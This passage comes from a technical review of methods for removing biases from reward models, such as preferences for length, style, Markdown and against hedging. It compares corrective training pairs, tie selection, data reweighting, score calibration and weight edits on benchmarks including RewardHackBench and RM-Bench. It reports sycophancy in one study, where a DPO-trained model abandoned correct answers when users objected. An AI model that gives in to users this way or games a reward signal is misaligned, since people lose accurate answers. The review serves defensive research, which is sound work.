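| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary data alone, produced 60 to 71% of the improvement, so a study without it would have greatly overstated the effect of the targeted pairs. The category percentages imply that the test has 967 pairs. With the targeted set, FsfairX got about 30 more of them right than with the control, RM-Mistral-7B about 24 more, and the Skywork model about 4 more. Differences of that size could be due to chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

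JudgeBiasBench gives better evidence for targeting, since ordinary data produced only a third of the gain there for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B. Ordinary data also lowered all three models' accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench, while the mix with targeted pairs raised it for two of them. On the style part, targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones, which is odd because several of the suspected biases concern style.

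The Skywork model hardly changed on either test, although it still got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong. All three models started at different accuracies on RewardHackBench but ended at about 78%. Perhaps the remaining errors come from failing to notice what is wrong with a response, which examples of this kind don't teach. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, the targeted sets changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.7 points.

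### Larger corrective sets

In the earlier *OffsetBias* paper, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) mixed 8,504 corrective pairs into the main training data of 268,000 ordinary pairs, so that the corrective pairs made up about 3% of the total, and trained an AI grader on the mixture. They had first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a named bias, but these were rarely difficult enough. So they asked for well-written wrong answers that either contained a deliberate error or answered a slightly different question. They then discarded every pair that two existing graders both judged correctly.

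The grader's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 85.0% on 80 hand-made trick cases, each shown in both orders. Its accuracy on length cases rose only from 76.5% to 85.3%, or three more correct verdicts out of 34.

Park and colleagues also corrected a reward model, FsfairX. They worried that direct fine-tuning would make it forget what it had learned, so they trained a second model on part of the original data plus the new pairs and averaged the two models' weights. Accuracy on length cases doubled from 41.2% to 82.4%. But it fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on cases where the wrong answer repeats a familiar fact or saying, and total accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 77.5%. These categories are tiny, but a drop from 22 correct verdicts to 14 out of 24 is large enough to take seriously. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias.

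The study varied the type of example but not the amount. Leaving out the 3,062 off-topic pairs lowered the grader's accuracy on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, by 14.2 points, while leaving out the 5,442 pairs with deliberate errors lowered it by 3.8. The off-topic pairs had the larger effect partly because one section of LLMBar contains pairs made the same way. On a second test, of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the pairs with errors mattered more.

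The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected had been trained on the Skywork data, which includes some of Park and colleagues' pairs. Those pairs are counterexamples to length bias, yet the models still chose the longer response 60% of the time. This fits the theory that corrective pairs in a large mixture have to outweigh the rest of the data.

*DynaCF* (2026) adds no pairs to the training data. Before training, it makes simple rule-based changes to the surface of chosen responses, then uses the altered versions to decide how much weight each ordinary example gets during training. The method applies only when a developer is training the reward model anyway.

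In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used the largest corrective set, with 412,286 training pairs for length bias alone. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer response was labeled better. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways, changing the length while keeping the meaning, and changing the meaning while keeping the length. The researchers counted an original pair as biased if a model's preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons once the lengths changed. The 23,651 biased pairs each supplied about 17 training examples, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

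Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The corrected model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, and its accuracy on the easier chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Guessing would score 50% on either test, so the correction may have removed the model's preference for length and left it with almost no preferences of any kind.

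The labels may be part of the reason. When shortening a long answer reversed the model's preference, Kim and colleagues used the reversed preference as the correct label without a human check. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the original verdicts, which made each of their examples more reliable.

The corrected reward models look better when judged by the language models trained with them. Those language models had a length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat of 36 to 37%, compared with 19% when training used the uncorrected reward model, and their responses were about half as long. Training with ODIN, a reward model built to ignore length, produced equally short responses but a win rate of only 12%. So the corrected reward models must have kept some useful information about quality that RewardBench didn't detect.

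Kim and colleagues also ran the correction with LoRA, but the same 412,286 pairs had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 24.8%. They suggest the cause was freezing the layer that produces the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed their models substantially with LoRA and a four-hundredth of the data, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the failure. A large set can fail where a small one works if the training procedure doesn't let the model change. These results also don't show that length bias needs hundreds of thousands of examples, because Kim and colleagues didn't try a smaller set.

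### Why general robustness takes millions

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used 26 million pairs, at least 26,000 times as many as any of Bharadwaj and colleagues' single-bias sets. It aimed to produce a reward model that judges well across chat, mathematics, code, safety and factual questions, and resistance to style was one of several benefits. Correcting for jargon means changing how the model responds to one feature, while a generally robust model has to recognize what is wrong with a response in each of these areas. No single direction in the model contains that knowledge.

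On RM-Bench's Hard split, where the worse response has the richer style, accuracy rose from 46.6% in an older 8B Skywork model to 86.5% in the new one. Accuracy also rose from 74.7% to 95.0% on the Normal split, where style plays no part, so removing a style bias may not explain all of the gain on Hard.

The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly separate the two effects by converting each accuracy into the score gap that would produce it. The older model's gap in favor of the better response is 1.08 points on Normal and −0.14 on Hard, so the richer style reduced it by about 1.2 points. The new model's gaps are 2.94 and 1.86, a reduction of about 1.1. Between Easy and Hard, the reduction is 2.2 points for the older model and 1.6 for the new one, so by this comparison the effect of style fell more, but still only by about a quarter. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it measures style relative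 to how much the models' score gaps vary. It suggests that most of the improvement came from a stronger response to quality, which outweighed the effect of style more often than before.

More data helped only when it was curated. In experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. The theory of spurious features predicts this result for more data of the same kind. Adding more curated pairs kept improving the model, and an 8B model trained on about 290,000 of them outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

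Human curation mattered most. In a smaller comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. The annotators used search engines to check facts and had code run to see whether it worked. Language models were then shown similar human-labeled examples and labeled many more pairs, concentrating on the kinds that the current reward model got wrong.

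Even with 26 million pairs, the result depended heavily on the model being trained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained seven models on the same curated data, and their accuracy on the Hard split ranged from 54.8% for the smallest (0.6B parameters) to 86.5% for the 8B Llama model. A Qwen model of the same size as the Llama model reached only 70.1%.

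## Which examples correct the most, and where do returns diminish?

A tie, meaning a pair of equally good responses, corrects a reward model only if the model scores the two differently, so some ties in any collection have almost no effect. Choosing the useful ones can cut the number needed by a third to two thirds. This reduction is largest for small sets and disappears as the selected set approaches the whole collection. An alternative called patterning changes how much each existing pair counts in training, without adding examples. Both methods work only for a bias that the developer can already identify or measure.

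### Ranking ties

Moya and colleagues developed the selection method in *Selective Tie Learning*. A developer first trains a model on ordinary preference pairs, which gives it the bias, then creates candidate ties by changing only the spurious features of winning responses. The biased model scores every candidate, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the original pairs and the highest-ranked ties.

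The most exact ranking uses each tie's influence, which is the rate at which the bias would fall if training gave that tie a little weight. In a linear model,

influence ∝ tanh(m/2) × a

where m is the score gap between the tied responses. The alignment, a, measures how far a push against this particular gap reduces the model's overall bias once its other weights have readjusted. Alignment can have the opposite sign to the gap, in which case the tie makes the bias worse. Moya and colleagues tested the formula by adding one tie at a time to a linear model and refitting it. The predictions had an overall error of about 4% and the right direction for 99.8% of ties, including every tie that the formula predicted would do harm.

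Calculating influence in a language model takes a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the training loss. Ranking ties by the size of their score gap alone takes less. If the differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as those in the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the size of the gap. A larger gap makes the tie's push on the model stronger and more likely to point in a useful direction. By this formula, a tie with a two-point gap should have 3.3 times as much influence as one with a one-point gap, and a tie with a half-point gap about a quarter as much.

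The lower-compute ranking closely matched influence in the linear model and on Llama's hotel task. It did better on Llama's emoji task, where the influence scores were only approximate.

### How much selection saves

Moya and colleagues compared the ties with the largest score gaps to random ties from the same pool. The linear model had 1,000 original pairs and a pool of 500 ties, and every other model had 5,000 original pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table shows how many random ties each selected set matched or beat on a test that reversed the spurious correlation.

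| Model and task | Selected ties | Random ties matched or beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties, selection raised Llama's accuracy on the reversed test from 74.6% to 92.1% for hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% for emojis. Qwen gained more on hotels, from 27.2% to 62.6%, but that result comes from a single run, and its accuracy fell by almost ten points when the number of selected ties rose from 300 to 400.

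A model could also do well on the reversed test by learning the opposite bias. Moya and colleagues therefore tested the models on data in which the spurious features were unrelated to quality, so a bias in either direction would hurt performance. Selection still helped Llama, which scored 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis.

Selection also reduced the score gaps between equally good responses. Training on 500 selected ties left 22% of the typical gap on hotels and 31% on emojis. Based on the curve fitted earlier to the results for random ties, matching those gaps would take about 1,200 random ties for hotels and 1,000 for emojis, so each selected tie was worth at least two random ones.

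Removing the bias can lower accuracy on data like the original training set, where the spurious feature still predicts the winner. Training on the whole pool lowered Llama's accuracy on such data from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis but left it unchanged for hotels.

### Where the curve flattens

Llama's accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 30.5% without ties. The first 100 selected ties added 25 points, the next 400 added about 9 points per hundred, and the last 1,500 added only 0.2 points per hundred, or 3 points in total. However, accuracy levels off before the bias is gone. The last 1,500 ties still cut the score gap from 22% to 13% of its original size.

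Selection's advantage over random choice also shrinks, from 17.5 points at 500 hotel ties to zero at 2,000, because both methods are then using the same ties. So the narrowing partly reflects the limited size of the pool.

Returns also diminish because training on one tie shrinks the score gaps on similar ties, leaving less to correct in them. The ranking doesn't reflect this because it scores every tie only once, using the original biased model.

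Overlap between examples can make data selection worse than chance. Two near-duplicates can each look valuable alone, although adding both does little more than adding one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied data selection in general in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. When they chose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, standard influence rankings did worse than random selection. Their method subtracts each candidate's overlap with the examples already chosen, and it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks.

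*Selective Tie Learning* makes no such correction but still beats random selection, perhaps because all the ties in each pool target the same bias. The result might differ for a pool that covers several biases, because ranking by score gap would favor ties for the strongest bias and could neglect the weaker ones.

The size of the original dataset matters too. In their earlier work on ties, Moya and colleagues found that ties made little visible difference to a small neural network trained on few original pairs, because sampling error was the larger problem. The benefit appeared as the original dataset grew.

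*Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how many ties a developer should use. A developer could train with progressively more ties and stop when the score gap on held-out ties no longer falls, but each amount tested requires another training run.

The language-model tasks are also artificial, with invented hotels and inserted emojis, so the tied responses are equal in everything but the spurious features. With natural responses, a large score gap may mean that one response is actually better. Ranking by gap would then put these false ties at the top, and training on them would weaken the model's judgment of quality. People could check the highest-ranked ties before training, which would take less work than checking the whole pool.

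### When the bias is spread across the data

Selecting examples by influence beats choosing them at random only when some examples matter more than others. The advantage is roughly the number of ties chosen multiplied by the difference between their average influence and the pool's average.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias that comes close to this case. The developers of the language model OLMo-3-7B trained it with DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, which made it abandon 32% of its correct answers when a user objected, up from 12%. Yet a search of the data found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in.

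The likely source was which models wrote the responses. In almost half of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on only those pairs produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the chosen and rejected responses swapped produced 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for the bias, but the bias did not decrease, although removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63% in earlier work. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset without reducing the bias. These results come from language models trained with DPO, not from reward models, but they show that training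 data can cause a bias even when there is no small set of bad examples to remove. Blank and colleagues suggest generating the chosen and rejected responses with similarly sycophantic models.

### Reweighting the existing pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues corrected a reward model without adding any preference pairs. They weighted each of 74,508 pairs from the older Skywork data, so that a pair with a weight of 2 counts twice in training and one with a weight of 0 is ignored. Patterning sets the weights in five steps.

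1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by adding small random changes to its parameters during further training. Record each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits.
3. For each pair, calculate how its loss varies with the loss on each split. If a pair's loss tends to be low when the Hard loss is low, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss.
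4. Choose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. Then solve for the smallest overall change in weights that should produce it.
5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

About 5% of pairs received negative weights. Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in these pairs, so the method flips some labels as well as reweighting the pairs.

The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of general quality. The milder version makes smaller changes to the weights, and the detailed version sets separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

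| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main version | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Milder version | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Detailed version | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The main version gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, and overall accuracy barely changed. SteerRM edits a reward model's internal representation without retraining it, and its largest reported gain on Hard was 13.2 points, with a different model.

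The loss on Easy is part of the correction, because some of the unweighted model's accuracy there came from style. If we convert accuracies into score gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula, as before, the difference between the Easy and Hard gaps falls from about 2.3 points to 0.8, while the Normal gap barely changes. By this measure, which is not in the paper, patterning removed about two thirds of the effect of style without improving the model's judgment of quality. By contrast, the curated pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* mostly improved judgment of quality.

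Stronger reweighting brought diminishing returns here too. The milder version gained 9.2 points on Hard with almost no loss on RewardBench 2, while the next 5 points came with a loss of about 1.2 points there. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting only by the difference in length between the two responses. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, but Easy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, so the model had become biased against rich style. They tested only one strength of this method, and a milder one might have done better.

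The gain on Hard also varied widely by type of prompt. Accuracy rose by 36 points on chat, 13.7 on mathematics and 0.3 on code. Chat makes up a tenth of RM-Bench's prompts but counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it accounted for nearly two thirds of the average gain.

### A side effect and its cause

Patterning made the model much worse at judging responses to prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The model should score a helpful answer above a refusal on these prompts, but its accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

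Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and found 2,112 where the chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Of these pairs, 27% had negative weights, which swapped their labels and trained the model to prefer the refusal. Length explained only about 60% of the reduction in weight, since other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of 0.56.

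To test this explanation, they set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained the model. The accuracy loss on the affected Easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. Less than 3% of the training data had therefore caused most of that loss without contributing to the improvement. The detailed version lost only 1.7 points on the same comparisons, but it did more harm on RewardBench 2.

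### Using the weights on other models

Estimating the effects of the training pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and every new target then needs another training run. Wang and colleagues avoided repeating the estimation for three other models by reusing the weights from Gemma 2 9B.

| Model trained with the weights | Change on Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 |
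| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the original. A developer might therefore calculate weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one from the same family, although Wang and colleagues tested only weights from the 9B model. The gain on Llama was less than twice its standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

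### The data these methods still need

Both methods use more data than the examples they add to training. For language models, *Selective Tie Learning* built and scored 2,000 ties to train on 500. The savings in computation are also modest. Using 500 ties instead of 2,000 reduced the final training set from 7,000 comparisons to 5,500, but ranking the ties required a biased model trained on the original 5,000. Selection therefore saves computation only if that model already exists, as it would when a developer is correcting a bias found after training.

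Ranking examples by influence requires extra examples to measure that influence on, while ranking by score gap does not. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used 100 validation pairs to score about 8,500 comparisons of summaries, and Moya and colleagues used 500 held-out ties.

Patterning adds no preference pairs, but it relies on all of RM-Bench's nearly 12,000 labeled comparisons, which is more than most of the corrective fine-tuning sets contain.

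Wang and colleagues measured the improvement on the same RM-Bench prompts they used to set the weights. RewardBench 2 uses different prompts, but they consulted it when choosing the targets, and it doesn't isolate style bias. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 14.2-point gain would appear on new prompts. The tests on other models have the same limitation because they used the same RM-Bench prompts.

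## Can a bias be removed without retraining?

Some biases can be removed without retraining. A developer who can name a bias can correct the reward model's finished scores or edit the internal numbers that produce them. Patterning needed thousands of labeled comparisons to reweight the training data. The methods here that avoid retraining need a few hundred at most, and some need none, although these figures often exclude data used to tune the correction.

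### Correcting the finished scores

Post-hoc calibration changes scores after the reward model has produced them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as a sum of the response's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

They assume that long responses are on average no better than short ones. If so, any tendency of the average score to rise with length must come from the bonus, so the average score of responses of similar length can stand in for it. The corrected gap between responses A and B is

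r(A) − r(B) − (average score near A's length − average score near B's length)

Suppose a 2,000-character response scores 3.0 and an 800-character response to the same prompt scores 2.6. If responses of about 2,000 characters average 2.5 and those of about 800 average 1.8, length accounts for a 0.7-point advantage. Subtracting that from the longer response's 0.4-point lead leaves −0.3, so the shorter response wins.

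The main version of the method fits a separate straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses close to that length and less to outliers. It needs scored responses but no preference labels, and it corrected about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the average RewardBench score by 2.9 points, or 3.1 when combined with a fixed penalty per character. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. But RewardBench favors short answers. Always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its Chat Hard section, so pushing a model toward short answers raises its RewardBench score even if the model had no length bias. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant, the RewardBench gain was largest with a constant of 1.4, which is more correction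 than is needed to stop length from affecting the reward.

The paper's training experiments, in which language models were trained with DPO on preference data labeled using corrected scores, give better evidence. With FsfairX as the reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose steadily as the correction got stronger.

| Strength of correction | Length-adjusted win rate | Average response, in characters |
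|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| 0.4 | 46.4% | 2,340 |
| 0.8 | 50.3% | 2,028 |
| 1.0 | 51.4% | 1,867 |

Huang and colleagues tested how much data the method needs by repeating the calibration on random subsets of RewardBench, ranging from 1% to 50% of its 2,985 pairs. The improvement stayed fairly stable, and they conclude that a few hundred scored responses are enough. That is plausible, because the method estimates a single smooth curve.

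The main weakness is that the curve pools responses to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues applied the method to chat responses, the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, where each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions, calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%.

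The same settings can also suit one reward model and overcorrect another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the calibration on RM-Bench with two reward models, FsfairX and the 2-billion-parameter GRM.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, calibrated | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
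| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

For GRM, the lower accuracy on Easy is mostly the intended result, as it was with patterning, though Shinoda and colleagues count it as a drawback. Measured as a score gap, again converted from accuracy with the Bradley-Terry formula, GRM's style effect fell from 2.0 points to 0.1. FsfairX's went from 2.0 to −1.0, so it now favors plain responses. A developer would need test pairs to find out whether the correction had removed the bias or reversed it.

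In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to model how reward varies with length. They find that reward rises almost linearly with length among short responses, flattens among longer ones and sometimes dips slightly at the end. A fixed penalty per character can't match that shape. Zhao and colleagues say Huang and colleagues' method can't either, but that method fits a series of local lines, which can follow a curve.

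The paper's own method, FiMi-RM, does retrain the reward model, using 30,000 preference samples and a penalty whenever the scores correlate with the fitted curve. Training switches between the reward model and the network that fits the curve every eight steps, which updates the curve as the bias changes. The corrected model became more accurate on pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response and less accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, partly because people had chosen the longer response in 58% of the test pairs.

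### Deleting a direction

Calibration requires a feature that a program can measure, such as length or the number of headings. Hedging is hard to count, but a developer can write the same answer with and without it. Fein and colleagues use pairs like these to find the direction that encodes a bias, then delete that direction.

Let h be the hidden state, the list of thousands of numbers that a reward model computes from a response just before scoring it. The direction p is

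p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), scaled to length 1

and the corrected hidden state is

h′ = h − α (p·h) p

The dot product p·h measures the component of h along p. Setting α to 1 removes all of that component, and setting it to 0.5 removes half. To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

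Most reward models compute the score as w·h, where w is a list of scoring weights. In that case,

w·h′ = w·h − α (p·h)(w·p) = (w − α (w·p) p)·h

Deleting the direction p from every hidden state therefore gives the same scores as deleting it once from the scoring weights. When α is 1, the edited score doesn't depend on p, whether the model originally rewarded or penalized the feature. Like a tie, the edit has a natural stopping point at zero, and it overshoots only if α is above 1.

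The calculation depends only on which response has the feature, so it uses no preference labels. Deleting the bias direction can still harm the model's judgment of quality if it overlaps with the quality direction. The deletion removes a share of the quality weight equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. That share is 1% when the cosine is 0.1 and 25% when it is 0.5.

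### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. They used 500 questions to find the directions on three of their datasets and 1,172 on the fourth. They didn't test how the results change with fewer questions.

For length bias, each pair contained a short correct solution to a mathematics problem and a longer rewrite of it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model picked the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was long than when it was short. An unbiased model would score zero.

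| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The same procedure corrected DeBERTa's preference for long answers and removed most of the penalty that three of the four newer models applied to them. In all four newer models, accuracy when the correct answer was short changed by less than a point.

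The exception is the Llama-based Skywork model, which kept almost three quarters of its gap. To check whether length occupies a single direction, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long responses from short ones by their hidden states, deleted the direction it used and trained another. For this model, the first classifier scored 0.999 and the second 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Little linear information about length remained after the deletion, so the rest of the gap may have another cause, such as long solutions having more steps for the model to penalize. For the smallest Skywork model, the second classifier still scored 0.77, which suggests that this model encodes length in several directions.

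For hedging, each pair contained two versions of the same answer, one stated plainly and the other after an admission of uncertainty. Before the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the effect of hedging ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The correction also made the models' preferences more informative about their own uncertainty. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models initially preferred the plain version of a correct answer 92% of the time on questions they judged correctly and 81% of the time on questions they got wrong. After the correction, these figures were 65% and 40%. A strong general bias against hedging had apparently hidden much of this information.

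Correcting position bias required one direction for each of the four slots in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over the datasets, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the slots fell from 22 points to 6. For the four newer models it fell only from 7.0 to 6.3, although Fein and colleagues class position with length and hedging as biases that a linear edit can correct. The method did not work for sycophancy.

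They also tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection. For chat, they computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts, so no responses had to be rewritten. The average correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five corrected models selected better responses than their uncorrected versions in a length-adjusted comparison. The corrected AllenAI model selected worse ones, winning 46% of comparisons. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

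### Switching off formatting features

A direction found by averaging may mix several properties. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these properties with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Here, each layer has a dictionary of 131,072 features.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a version that had the same words but no markup. Sun and colleagues looked for features in the reward model that responded strongly and consistently to the markup, and set the top ten to zero whenever the model scored a response. Most of the strongest candidates were in the reward model's first few layers, and some responded to particular symbols, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

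Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. For the older 8B Skywork model, the difference between the Easy and Hard score gaps shrank by a little over a third. Rich responses in RM-Bench are also longer and more detailed, and removing Markdown features does not affect any preference for length or detail.

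SteerRM is the only one of these editing methods whose developers varied the number of pairs. They did so on the older Skywork model.

| Pairs | Of the ten features chosen with 500 pairs, share found | Change on Easy | Change on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | −8.1 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 60% | −0.9 | +1.4 |
| 500 | 100% | −5.0 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 90% | −4.7 | +6.8 |

With 100 pairs, the method hardly reduced the bias, though average accuracy was comparable to that with 500. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that 100 pairs give results comparable to 500. The benefit of adding pairs seems to level off somewhere between 100 and 500, but this is based on one model and one set of pairs at each size. The source of the pairs also mattered. With 500 pairs taken from RM-Bench itself, the gain on Hard was 13.2 points, but the test then included material used to find the features.

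Sun and colleagues also tried a version without the autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that the autoencoder is necessary. But this version subtracted the same average difference between Markdown and plain text from every response's hidden states, even when the response had no Markdown. Direction removal instead deletes each response's own component along the bias direction. Fein and colleagues used it in the final layer without an autoencoder, and their length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a percentage point.

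### Editing the scoring weights with a few dozen pairs

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) report the smallest corrective sets in *HARVE*. Their method edits only the scoring weights, and they test it on RewardHackBench, which He and colleagues used to compare targeted and ordinary data. The main part of the benchmark has 784 pairs of answers about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys helped prepare them, and three law students reviewed them. Each pair has a good answer and one of almost the same length with a single planted flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing "likely". There are eight kinds of flaw, with about 100 pairs each.

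Liu, Bo and colleagues used a fifth of these pairs, 157 in all, to find directions, or about 20 pairs per kind of flaw. For each reward model, they targeted the three or four kinds it handled worst, which gave them 59 to 80 pairs. They then kept only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher. That left 21 to 48 pairs per model, with an average of nine per direction and only three for some directions.

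Each direction is the average hidden state of the flawed answers minus that of the good ones, scaled to length 1. The edit is

w′ = w − α P w

where P w is the part of the scoring weights that lies in the space spanned by the directions. This is the same operation as Fein and colleagues' removal of several directions, but the pairs are different. Theirs isolate a feature, while these contain mistakes that the model actually made.

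With only the fooled pairs, the directions had an average cosine of 0.24 with the scoring weights, compared with −0.05 when all training pairs were included. Liu, Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that fooled pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards. Part of the increase comes from the selection itself, because they kept only pairs in which the difference raised the score. The improvement on new pairs is stronger evidence for their claim.

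The formula also implies that when α is 1, the average score gap on the pairs behind each direction becomes exactly zero, even though one answer in each pair is worse. When α is 1.25, the better answers lead on average by a quarter of the original gap. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE removes the preference and adds a penalty. This resembles training on one-sided pairs and carries the same risk of overshooting.

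The table shows accuracy on new pairs with the targeted flaws. The last column, calculated from the results, is the share of the original errors that the edit removed.

| Reward model | Fooled pairs | Before | Fine-tuned | Edited | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 48 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 69% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 49% |
| GRM Llama 3B | 43 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 68% |
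| RM-Mistral 7B | 37 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 70% |
| FsfairX 8B | 33 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 69% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, older | 30 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 54% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | 23 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 70% |
| InternLM2 20B | 21 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 57% |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points, but their results for individual models average 24.0. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of the eight models in their results, although they write that it rose for every model.

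The experiments varied the strength of the edit but not the number of examples for each model, so comparing models gives only weak evidence about how the number of examples matters. An edit based on 23 pairs removed 70% of one model's errors, and one based on 46 pairs removed 49% of another's. There is no sign that the models with more pairs did better.

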